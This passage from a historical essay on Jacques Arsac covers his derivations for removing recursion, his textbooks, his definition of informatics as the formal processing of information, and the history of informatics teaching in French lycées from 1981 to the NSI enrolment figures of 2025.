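The new program was not much faster than what already existed. Arsac's main loop runs A(m, n) − n − 2 times and Rice's A(m, n) − 1 times, a negligible difference for a function that grows this fast. Arsac could only guess that the running times were similar, because they increase too quickly with m for experiments. He cared about the method that led to the program. He called the paper an exercise in style and a limiting case, but said that the method had also worked on many other examples. The next article in the same journal issue, *Calculs ascendants du programme d'Ackermann* (Berry, 1977), analysed the new program.

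### How much work do the rules do?

Arsac argued that the final program needs no proof of its own, because it comes from a correct definition by correct steps. The only hard fact to prove along the way was the one about the stack, which is far easier to prove than the finished program. The argument is good, but it depends on every step being right. In the paper he left the proof about the stack to the reader, omitted the calculation that removes the last recursive call, and took some later steps as obvious. He also sketched a direct proof of the final program, which would have been a sensible check on such a long derivation.

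The rules also don't show which changes to a program will be useful. When Arsac had no clear aim, his rule of thumb was to rearrange each loop so that only one place in it sent the computer back to the start. He mentions another simplification that looks natural but doesn't help. A programmer can also end up with a program he has good reason to trust but doesn't yet understand. When Arsac reached a short program, he still had to work out how it computed the function, because he had produced it by general methods without any strategy in mind.

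Arsac answered the objection that so much rewriting invites mistakes. He said the rules are no harder than a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), which children learn at school, and that a computer can help to apply them. In his experience, people made fewer errors this way than when they programmed directly, but he gave no figures and had much more practice than most.

The other objection was that most real programs are simple enough to write without this method. As a teacher, Arsac was not convinced, because he had seen programmers paralysed by the fear of starting from an inefficient idea, and others who made their programs incredibly complicated to save a few instructions. Someone who knows that a program is easy to transform can start with a clear version and worry about speed later. I find this the better defence of the method because it applies to programs far more ordinary than Ackermann's.

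### Later papers

In 1979 Arsac published "Syntactic source to source transforms and program manipulation" in the *Communications of the ACM*, a leading American computing journal. Source-to-source transforms, unlike a compiler, turn one readable program into another. In 1982 he and Yves Kodratoff published "Some techniques for recursion removal from recursive functions". The Académie des sciences lists both papers among his most representative publications and calls the result of this research "analytic programming". *La fonction d'Ackermann* (Arsac, 1986) returns to his old example and removes the recursion in a new way.

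*From recursion to iteration*, a later paper, describes general and powerful methods for turning recursive programs into iterative ones as still "extremely challenging" to develop, despite much study. This does not quite contradict Arsac, who in 1977 offered his general method to human programmers and expected it to be more flexible than a catalogue of patterns only when the work did not need to be automated.

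The database entry *Jacques J. Arsac* lists only eight publications from 1962 to 1987, including a textbook and a paper on algorithms for checking the Syracuse conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. The list is incomplete because it omits his work in optics and radio astronomy. Nivat recalled that Arsac neglected to publish much of his work.

### The textbooks

*La construction de programmes structurés* (1977) was the book closest to this research. The Institut de programmation had issued a shorter version in 1975 as *Nouvelles leçons de programmation*, and Arsac was still using that title when he announced the Dunod edition, so the two are almost certainly the same work. In the Ackermann paper, he referred readers to the book for his general methods of removing recursion, the use of assertions while writing a program, and languages that have no assignment instruction. These topics are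 difficult for beginners, so the book probably suited students who could already program.

A year later he translated and annotated Henry Ledgard's *Proverbes de programmation* (1978), a book of 26 rules and a method for programming better. He did so despite their disagreement over syntactic transformations.

He wrote *Premières leçons de programmation* (1980) for beginners. According to the library catalogue of the University of Annaba in Algeria, the book teaches the reader to design an algorithm before translating it into a programming language, and covers choices and loops, arrays, subprograms, and the main searching and sorting methods. It reached at least a third edition and appeared in Vietnamese.

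*Les bases de la programmation* (1983) was for more advanced readers. It was translated into Spanish and into English, as *Foundations of programming* (1985), with Fraser Duncan as the other named contributor. The bookseller Schweitzer lists the English edition for higher education and professional use. The book found some readers abroad. When a user at the Lund Institute of Technology in Sweden asked on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, how to turn recursion into iteration, Dae-Kyun Yoon of the University of Southern California recommended the book and the 1982 paper. Yoon warned, in the replies collected as *Summary of responses, recursive =?=> iterative (LONG)*, that they were "rather theoretical than practical". This criticism matters because Arsac had meant his transformations as a tool for practitioners, though it is only one reader's opinion.

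*Jeux et casse-tête à programmer* (1985) used games and puzzles as programming exercises, and it also appeared in German and Russian. The Russian version still had readers decades later. prog.world's *In the footsteps of Jacques Arsac* assumes that many programmers have come across the book, but describes it as archaic by now and its games as hard to persuade anyone to program. Its remedy is to rebuild some of the games as web pages and as a server that readers can write programs to play against.

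Arsac's last programming textbook, *Préceptes pour programmer*, appeared with Dunod in 1991 and later in Portuguese.

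## Why did he hold that informatics is a science, and who disagreed?

The syntactic rules in Arsac's programming research rewrite a program without regard to what its instructions do. He had already defined all of informatics by the same idea, that one can work on a text by its form alone. He reached this view slowly, and the main account of how is his own 1995 lecture.

### From silence to a definition

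In 1965 the CNRS held a meeting on whether to create a section for informatics. Arsac did not work for the CNRS and came only because Jean Delhaye of the Meudon observatory sent him in his place. The organisers asked him to take the minutes, which record no contribution from him. Most participants considered the computer a technical tool for calculation, with nothing scientific behind it except mathematics, although some marginal branches such as the study of algorithms had suddenly become important. One participant, Rigal, argued that a new discipline was forming, though it was too early to define.

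Arsac had forgotten the meeting until Pierre Mounier-Kuhn showed him a photocopy of the minutes, which Arsac had signed. Until then, he had thought that he recognised the new science very early. He now guessed that he had been in doubt at the time, since he would have spoken up if he had firmly believed either side. He deserves credit for telling this unflattering story, but it also shows how far his memory could mislead him about these years.

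His next fixed point is an IBM seminar at Blaricum in the Netherlands in the spring of 1968. He could date it because his interpreting headset also picked up French radio, and he heard about the student demonstrations in Paris while pretending to follow a speaker. At Blaricum the American computer scientist Alan Perlis gave him a duplicated text on the nature of computer science, which Arsac kept. By his account, it only worked out what the subject is not:

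- It is not the science of computers, because an instrument does not have a science of its own. Astronomy is not the science of telescopes.
- It is not a natural science that observes computers to find their laws, because people designed and built them.
- It is not the science of calculation, because that already exists and is called mathematics.

This is odd, because Perlis had taken the opposite position a year earlier. In a 1967 letter to the journal *Science*, he, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon defined computer science as the study of computers, and rejected the objection that computers are mere instruments like thermometers. Perlis may have changed his mind, or Arsac may have taken from the text only the arguments he agreed with. Either way, Arsac came home with a list of things that informatics was not.

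Late in 1968 he began writing a book on informatics for the general public, and ran into the question of what a memory cell contains, which he had carefully avoided with his students. People called the contents "information", but a cell can hold a number or an instruction, and nothing in it shows which. If a faulty program looks for an instruction in a cell where the programmer put a whole number, the computer treats the number as an instruction and carries on, with unpredictable results.

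Arsac found the answer on holiday in the Haute-Loire in 1969. His students had to distinguish a name from the value it stands for, and he asked himself which of the two information resembled. He decided that information is a container and that its meaning is the content, which cannot be determined from the container alone.

For a long time he thought this was a peculiarity of computer memory. Then, at a château in Normandy, he read the word TIME on a sundial. Its meaning seemed obvious, but the word before it was ULTIMAM, which is Latin. After perhaps half a minute he saw that "time" was the imperative of *timeo*, and that the inscription meant "fear the last one", that is, the last hour. Arsac concluded that something from outside has to settle whether the four letters are an English noun or a Latin command. That is true of the four letters alone, but some of the outside information in this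 case was the word ULTIMAM, which was also text on the sundial.

### The definition and its three steps

Arsac defined informatics as the science of processing information, considered as the formal support of knowledge. "Formal" here means that information is the text itself, whereas in everyday speech it is whatever teaches you something. What a text teaches depends on the reader. Arsac could learn nothing from a text in Japanese, which he could not read, or from an elementary book whose contents he already knew. Only the text itself is the same for everyone, so only the text can be the object of a science. Historians and journalists also work with information, but only informatics deals solely with the characters in the text.

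The work then has three steps. Suppose a town wants to know how many of its residents are widowed. Someone first represents each resident's marital status as a character, for example 1 for single, 2 for married and 3 for widowed (the codes are Arsac's). A program then processes the characters by their form. Here it counts the 3s, and it would do the same if 3 meant left-handed. Finally, someone who knows the context interprets the result as the number of widowed residents.

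For many years Arsac mostly emphasized the first two steps. The representation has to be unambiguous, or nobody will know which reading of the result is right. He thought that processing a text without regard to its meaning was a very new idea, until he discovered that Thomas Hobbes had proposed calculating with words in this way in the seventeenth century. He came to see the third step as a source of trouble only during the French presidential election of 1995. In his view, people who said the polls had been wrong had overlooked the undecided voters, whom the polls had also reported.

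The Académie française, the guardian of the French language, adopted nearly the same definition on a proposal from Philippe Dreyfus, who had also coined the word. Dreyfus told Arsac he regretted it, but Arsac thought it a stroke of genius. The online dictionary of the Office québécois de la langue française still defines *informatique* similarly, as the science of the automatic processing of information considered as the support of knowledge and human communication. Arsac left out "automatic" because he wanted to include processing without machines. His example was counting votes, where nobody considers what the candidates stand for.

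*La science informatique* (Arsac, 1970), the 233-page book he had begun in 1968, made the case for the new science. It was later translated into Spanish and Romanian.

### Two objections from an invented lawyer

By 1995 Arsac had defended this thesis for 25 years, and he put the objections he had met into a mock trial in which a group of education experts sue him for insulting them in print. Their lawyer, Maître Bafouillet (from a French verb meaning "to splutter"), attacks his definition but gives up rather easily, because Arsac wrote both parts.

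Bafouillet argues that the three steps describe every science. A physicist also represents phenomena in a formal theory, calculates without thinking about the physical meaning of the symbols, and interprets the result. Arsac replies that the physicist's first step is different in kind. A glass rod rubbed with a cat's skin attracts scraps of paper. The physicist needs a theory to say that the rubbing has torn electrified particles from the rod, but nobody needs one to write 2 for "married". Arsac agrees that the work is the same once the physicist has a model, and says this is why computers are so useful in physics.

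This reply works for his example, but he chose an easy one. Designing the records of a hospital or a bank means deciding which facts matter and how they relate, which is much closer to building a model than to numbering marital statuses. The reply also doesn't separate informatics from mathematics, where people had long worked on symbols by rules. The majority in 1965 saw no such separation, and their view is harder to answer than the one about physics.

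The lawyer also accuses him of plagiarism. Bafouillet says a 1962 thesis by Peter Lucas had already shown that computers are Turing machines and can therefore do only formal processing. A Turing machine, described by Alan Turing in 1936, is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. Arsac accepts Lucas's result but denies the plagiarism. He says Lucas dealt only with computers, leaving out formal processing done without them and how people turn knowledge into data or interpret the output.

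Arsac is right about the two outer steps. The theory of Turing machines does not cover what the symbols stand for, and many practical mistakes happen there. His argument about processing without computers is weaker, because Turing had modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Arsac added to the theory an account of how people use formal processing. This helps describe the subject, but it doesn't obviously give the new science any laws or theorems of its own.

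He also cited Herbert Simon, who in 1975 had described computer science as the study of the phenomena surrounding computers. Simon certainly thought it was a science, but his definition puts the machine at the centre, which Arsac had learned to reject from Perlis's text. The judge in the mock trial finds Arsac's arguments convincing, notes that scientists abroad have not taken a firm position, and postpones the verdict indefinitely.

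### Characters and ideas

Arsac found it unacceptable that the press called computers "electronic brains". He argued from his definition that the machine processes characters, whereas he himself considers ideas, and he developed this theme in *Les machines à penser* (1987). In the 1995 lecture he acknowledged that his conviction came before the argument. He firmly believed that he was not a kind of machine, but he was not trying to impose that belief on anyone. His definition cannot prove him right, because it describes what computers do, not what happens in a person's head.

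His remark about spelling checkers is a separate, testable claim. He said a checker can correct an error of form, such as "éléfan" for "éléphant", but not an error of meaning, such as "le mâle s'enfuit impuissant" (the male flees, powerless) where the writer meant "le mal" (evil). This was fair for the software of 1995, but current language models routinely correct such errors when the context shows what the writer meant. On its own, the sentence is good French, and nobody could be sure it was wrong. In a passage about good and evil, a model will normally restore "mal" because it has learned from vast amounts of text which words tend to appear together. ULTIMAM helped Arsac in much the same way.

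Arsac could have replied that a language model still works by form, since it turns text into numbers and calculates with them. But that would mean processing by form can catch the errors he attributed to meaning. His distinction between characters and ideas may still hold, but we can no longer use it to predict which tasks a machine will fail at.

### A subject or a tool?

Because Arsac held that informatics is a science, he thought schools should teach it like one. His main opponent was Jacques Hebenstreit (1926–2020), who taught at Supélec, an engineering school near Paris. They first clashed at an international seminar at Sèvres in March 1970. The participants agreed that secondary schools needed to teach informatics but disagreed on whether it should be a separate subject.

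The education ministry then followed Hebenstreit's approach in an experiment in 58 lycées, the schools for pupils of about 15 to 18. It trained teachers of all subjects to use computers in their own lessons, and Hebenstreit's team at Supélec designed a programming language for them, LSE, with French keywords. Wladimir Mercouroff, who ran the ministry's informatics programme, recalled the dispute in a tribute to Hebenstreit, *Informatique et numérique en éducation* (2025). Arsac, who had once taught Mercouroff physics, wanted specialist teachers, an agrégation in informatics and reserved hours in the timetable. Mercouroff and Hebenstreit thought informatics was broader than a traditional subject and should spread through all subjects.

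The two men sounded closer at the Centre Pompidou conference of November 1980. In the extracts that Baudé reproduces, Hebenstreit says that countries which rushed to teach programming had mass-produced "Fortran idiots". He feared that a new body of specialists would monopolise everything to do with computers and that other teachers would lose interest. But he also said that informatics would be indispensable as a separate subject, though only later. Arsac praised the 58-lycée experiment and said they differed only about speed. Hebenstreit replied that he basically agreed, but that two programmes would cost a lot of money and one might be sacrificed, in which case it should be the new one.

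Three ministers attended the conference, which may have made the speakers more polite, but the exchange suggests that the practical dispute was mostly about timing and money. Jean Saurel, the ministry's director of lycées, worried that taking hours from other subjects would cause a "monumental" fight.

### The informatics option

The ministry announced at the same conference that it would try both. Baudé (2014) describes what followed in *L'option informatique des lycées dans les années 80 et 90*. He was an officer of EPI, a teachers' association that campaigned for informatics in schools, and he sat on the option's scientific committee, so he knew the option well but was not neutral. He writes that Arsac had proposed a trial in a few lycées around Paris during the school year 1979–80. Arsac says that the minister, Christian Beullac, asked him to create the course in 1980, and the two accounts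 may both be true.

The option opened in 1981 to first-year pupils in about twelve lycées, with a syllabus that Arsac had proposed. It reached the second year in 1982 and the final year in 1983. Second-year pupils had an hour of lessons and an hour and a half of practical work a week. The option became official in 1985, and pupils could first take it as a regular baccalauréat exam in 1988. By Arsac's figures, it had spread to some 600 lycées and more than 60,000 pupils by 1990. The Académie des sciences records that he worked on the option for the ministry's inspectorate from 1987 to 1991.

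There were never enough informatics teachers. The ministry refused to create a CAPES, the usual recruitment exam for secondary teachers, or an agrégation in informatics, so lycées relied on retrained teachers of other subjects. In 1986 a new minister, René Monory, promised a corps of informatics teachers, but three years later Monique Grandbastien found in an official report that there was still no initial training for them.

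There were too few places, so head teachers selected pupils on their school records and mostly took the strong ones. A study in late 1984 found that two thirds of the pupils who had started in 1981 were by then in *terminale C*, the final-year class for mathematics and physics. Critics called the option elitist. Baudé accepts that it too often served the best pupils but blames the shortage, which the ministry could have fixed by training more teachers. The shortage does seem to explain the selection, but more teachers might not have changed who volunteered for extra lessons at awkward hours.

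In 1991 the national council for school programmes recommended giving priority to informatics as a tool. The ministry closed the option in 1992, according to Baudé to get mathematics teachers back. Sources disagree on the date. *L'informatique entre à l'école* (Neumann, Paloque-Bergès and Petitgirard, 2022) gives 1991, and Arsac's lecture implies 1990. Some may be dating the decision and others the end of the lessons. Arsac attacked the experts in several articles that he called very virulent, which is why there is a lawsuit in his mock trial.

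François Bayrou, a later minister, brought the option back in 1995, starting again with first-year pupils. Claude Allègre closed it in 1998, again for lack of teachers, though pupils already taking it could continue to the baccalauréat. Hebenstreit had feared that a separate subject would make other teachers lose interest in computers. But Baudé reports, without giving figures, that those teachers used computers more where the option worked well.

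### The speciality of 2019

Informatics returned in 2012 as a final-year course for pupils in the science stream. The 2019 lycée reform added a speciality called *numérique et sciences informatiques* (NSI), which takes four hours a week in the second year and six in the third. All first-year pupils also take a short course on digital science and technology. The state finally created the CAPES and agrégation in informatics that Arsac had wanted, first held in 2020 and 2022 respectively.

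Enrolment has been disappointing. In the autumn of 2025, 4.0% of final-year pupils in general education took NSI, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to Leduc and Miconnet (2026), in *Les choix d'enseignements de spécialité et d'enseignements optionnels à la rentrée 2025*. Only 15.5% of them were girls. SIF's *NSI au lycée général* (2026), from the French informatics society, gives the numbers behind these shares:

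| | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year pupils taking NSI | 36,905 | 34,803 |
| Final-year pupils taking NSI | 17,061 | 15,055 |

The total is just under 50,000 pupils in 2025, fewer than Arsac's figure of 60,000 for 1990. The comparison favours the old option, which was much lighter and also open to first-year pupils, but the lower number is still striking because the subject now has its own teachers.

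Part of the explanation lies in the structure of the lycée. Pupils choose three specialities in the second year and must drop one in the third, and 59.2% of those who had chosen NSI dropped it in 2025. Many lycées do not offer it at all: *La spécialité « Numérique et sciences informatiques »* (2024) puts the share at 44%. SIF expects another fall in 2026 and proposes, among other things, a three-hour option in "complementary informatics" for the final year. This would be rather like what Arsac started in 1981. (The figures for NSI leave out the technological and vocational streams, which have informatics courses of their own.)

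### A correspondent without a section

The Académie des sciences elected Arsac a correspondent on 28 April 1980, seven months before the conference at the Centre Pompidou. In 1995 he complained that the Académie had still not taken a clear position on whether informatics was a science, and that none of its sections had "informatics" in its title. He had Maître Bafouillet use this complaint as evidence against him, and answered that such institutions change slowly.

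The Académie's notice conflicts with this, since it places his election in the section for "mechanical and informatic sciences". It was written after his death in 2014, so it probably uses a later name for the section. The Académie des sciences adopted new statutes in the early 2000s, and its current structure includes a section of that name, which informatics shares with mechanics.

The Académie also came to agree with Arsac about schools. In May 2013, eight months before he died, it published a report on the teaching of informatics in France. According to *Un enseignement de l'informatique de culture générale pour tous les élèves* (Archambault, 2017), the report recommended making informatics a separate, compulsory subject for every secondary pupil, on the same footing as physics or biology.
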